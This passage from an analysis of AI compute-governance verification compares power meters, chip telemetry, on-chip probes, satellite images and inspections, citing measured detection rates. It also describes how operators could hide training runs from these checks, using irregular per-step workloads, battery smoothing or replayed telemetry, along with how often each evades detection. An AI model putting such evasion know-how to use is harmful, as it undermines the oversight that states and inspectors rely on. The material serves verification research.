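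Efficiency gains slightly weaken this kind of check, because a constant percentage error misses more computing with each generation of chips. If the 5.9% limit held for whole sites and newer chips, which nobody has shown, a 100 MW site could hide about 4,000 H100-equivalents if it used H100s and about 13,500 if it used Vera Rubin racks.

### Can power draw reveal training?

Enforcing an agreement that restricts training but lets companies serve users requires distinguishing between the two. Total power use doesn't help much. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that both need comparable amounts of power, but that training is steadier from hour to hour, while demand from users varies at random.

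Power meters that take readings more often give better evidence of AI training. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange their results about once a second, and power drops by around 30% during each exchange. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues tested a method that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, and averaging over a full second removes most of the signal.

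They then simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step was effective. The most successful version escaped detection in 73% of five-minute periods, but the detection method still caught 87% of those runs within a day. In a trial with a small model, training this way took 93% more computing to reach the same result.

That 93% overhead might not deter a government. Scher and Thiergart had considered a simpler trick, in which an operator slows training until the chips are only as busy as they would be when serving users. They estimated that this might double the time or the number of chips required, which is a similar overhead, and thought a determined state could accept that.

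An operator might also avoid the cost by placing batteries between the chips and the meter to smooth out the rhythm, though the equipment would be expensive and would wear out. Honest operators could face false accusations, because some large batches of work for users have a similar rhythm. The method also can't measure the size of a training run, so it would be of limited use at a site where small runs are legal.

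Better chips don't directly weaken this method, because it doesn't depend on how much computing a watt provides. But as chips improve, a training run of fixed size uses a smaller share of a site's power. The main run in the simulations used 90% of the AI power. At the settings tested, the method also detected every run that the operator diluted with other work, but it hasn't been tried on a much smaller run in a real data centre.

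Sensors closer to the chips can detect more. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and took ten million readings a second. Five seconds of data were enough to separate training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. In the one that was hardest to detect, they mixed serving with small updates to a few of the model's parameters. A classifier that hadn't seen this disguise caught it 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule designed for it raised that to at least 98%.

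Rahman and Tajdari identified training without a probe, using nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, memory use and power. Their method was 98.2% accurate across nine GPU models, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. A classifier trained on one type of data-centre chip was usually more than 90% accurate on another, which suggests that inspectors wouldn't have to build a new one for each generation of chips.

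However, the operator controls the software that reports these readings and could replay old ones, so the method needs tamper-resistant chips. At the 3% false-alarm rate that Rahman and Tajdari found, a check of 100,000 GPUs doing only permitted work would also wrongly flag about 3,000 of them.

### How much should an agreement rely on power?

Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data-centre construction but rely more on the chips. They think monitoring data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where companies are less able to hide. A state, however, could supply its own electricity. They point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to generate tens of megawatts or more.

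They also doubt that work can be classified by power draw unless inspectors first get temporary access to the operator's code. Inspectors could then record what each permitted job looks like and later check that the site's activity still matches. To protect secrets, the inspectors might have to live on site for a time with restricted communications, and every new type of job would require another visit.

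They also propose a measure that doesn't depend on power. Inspectors would divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips and restrict the connections between groups, leaving enough capacity to send text to users but too little to train a large model efficiently. This measure also needs updating as chips improve, because 128 Rubin GPUs would have about the same computing capacity as 1,000 H100s.

Baker and colleagues give power meters a larger role, as one type of sensor in one of their six layers of verification. Inspectors would rerun some of the declared work to confirm it, then use the sensors to check that the chips had done no other computing. This is attractive because they could add the sensors to existing chips without having to trust the chips themselves. Security built into the chips could reveal more, but its record is poor. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and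 AMD's technologies of this kind.

At declared sites, Koopmanschap and Barten would use power meters alongside cameras, network monitoring and inspectors. If doubts remained, the authorities could cut the electricity to the whole site. For hidden sites, they would supplement satellite images with utility records, because a building that looks ordinary may still have an unusual electrical load. This requires the utility's cooperation, and an operator with its own generators could avoid detection through these records. Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to keep working as compute thresholds fall, and the search for hidden sites to fail first.

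All three therefore treat power as supporting evidence, and they disagree mainly about how much to trust it at sites that inspectors can enter. The newer experiments support some of Scher and Thiergart's caution, because so much work can go undetected when a meter is the only check, but they also show that disguising training adds considerable overhead.

The alternatives cost more in access and secrecy, as the table shows.

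| Method | Access required | Main cost or risk | Effect of more efficient chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | none | misses small sites | large |
| Utility records | the utility's cooperation | exposes ordinary customers' data | large |
| Chip register | chipmakers and owners | reveals how much computing each owner has | small if weighted by performance |
| Meter at a declared site | the site's power supply | allows a lot of hidden work if used alone | small |
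| Probe on each server | the hardware itself | may leak details of models | small |
| Rerunning declared work | code and data | could expose a developer's most valuable secrets | small |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | staff | depends on people's loyalty and honesty | very small |

Sensors detailed enough to detect cheating could also be used to steal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which similar measurements revealed the design of AI models and even their trained parameters. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on simple sensor designs, examine the devices for hidden functions and limit the data the devices can send out. Reruns would require a computer cluster that both sides trust, and Scher and Thiergart think that building one could take years.

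None of the three fully assesses the political difficulties. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, though these could stop an agreement before any technical limit does.

Many of the tools also aren't ready. Scher and Thiergart estimate it would take one to three years to add secure monitoring processors to existing servers, and two to five years to develop chips with stronger security and get them into general use. An agreement signed sooner would have to rely on inspectors, informants, sales records and power measurements. If it used a power trigger that nobody revised for five years, a site just below the trigger could end up with 3.7 times the computing the parties had agreed to allow.
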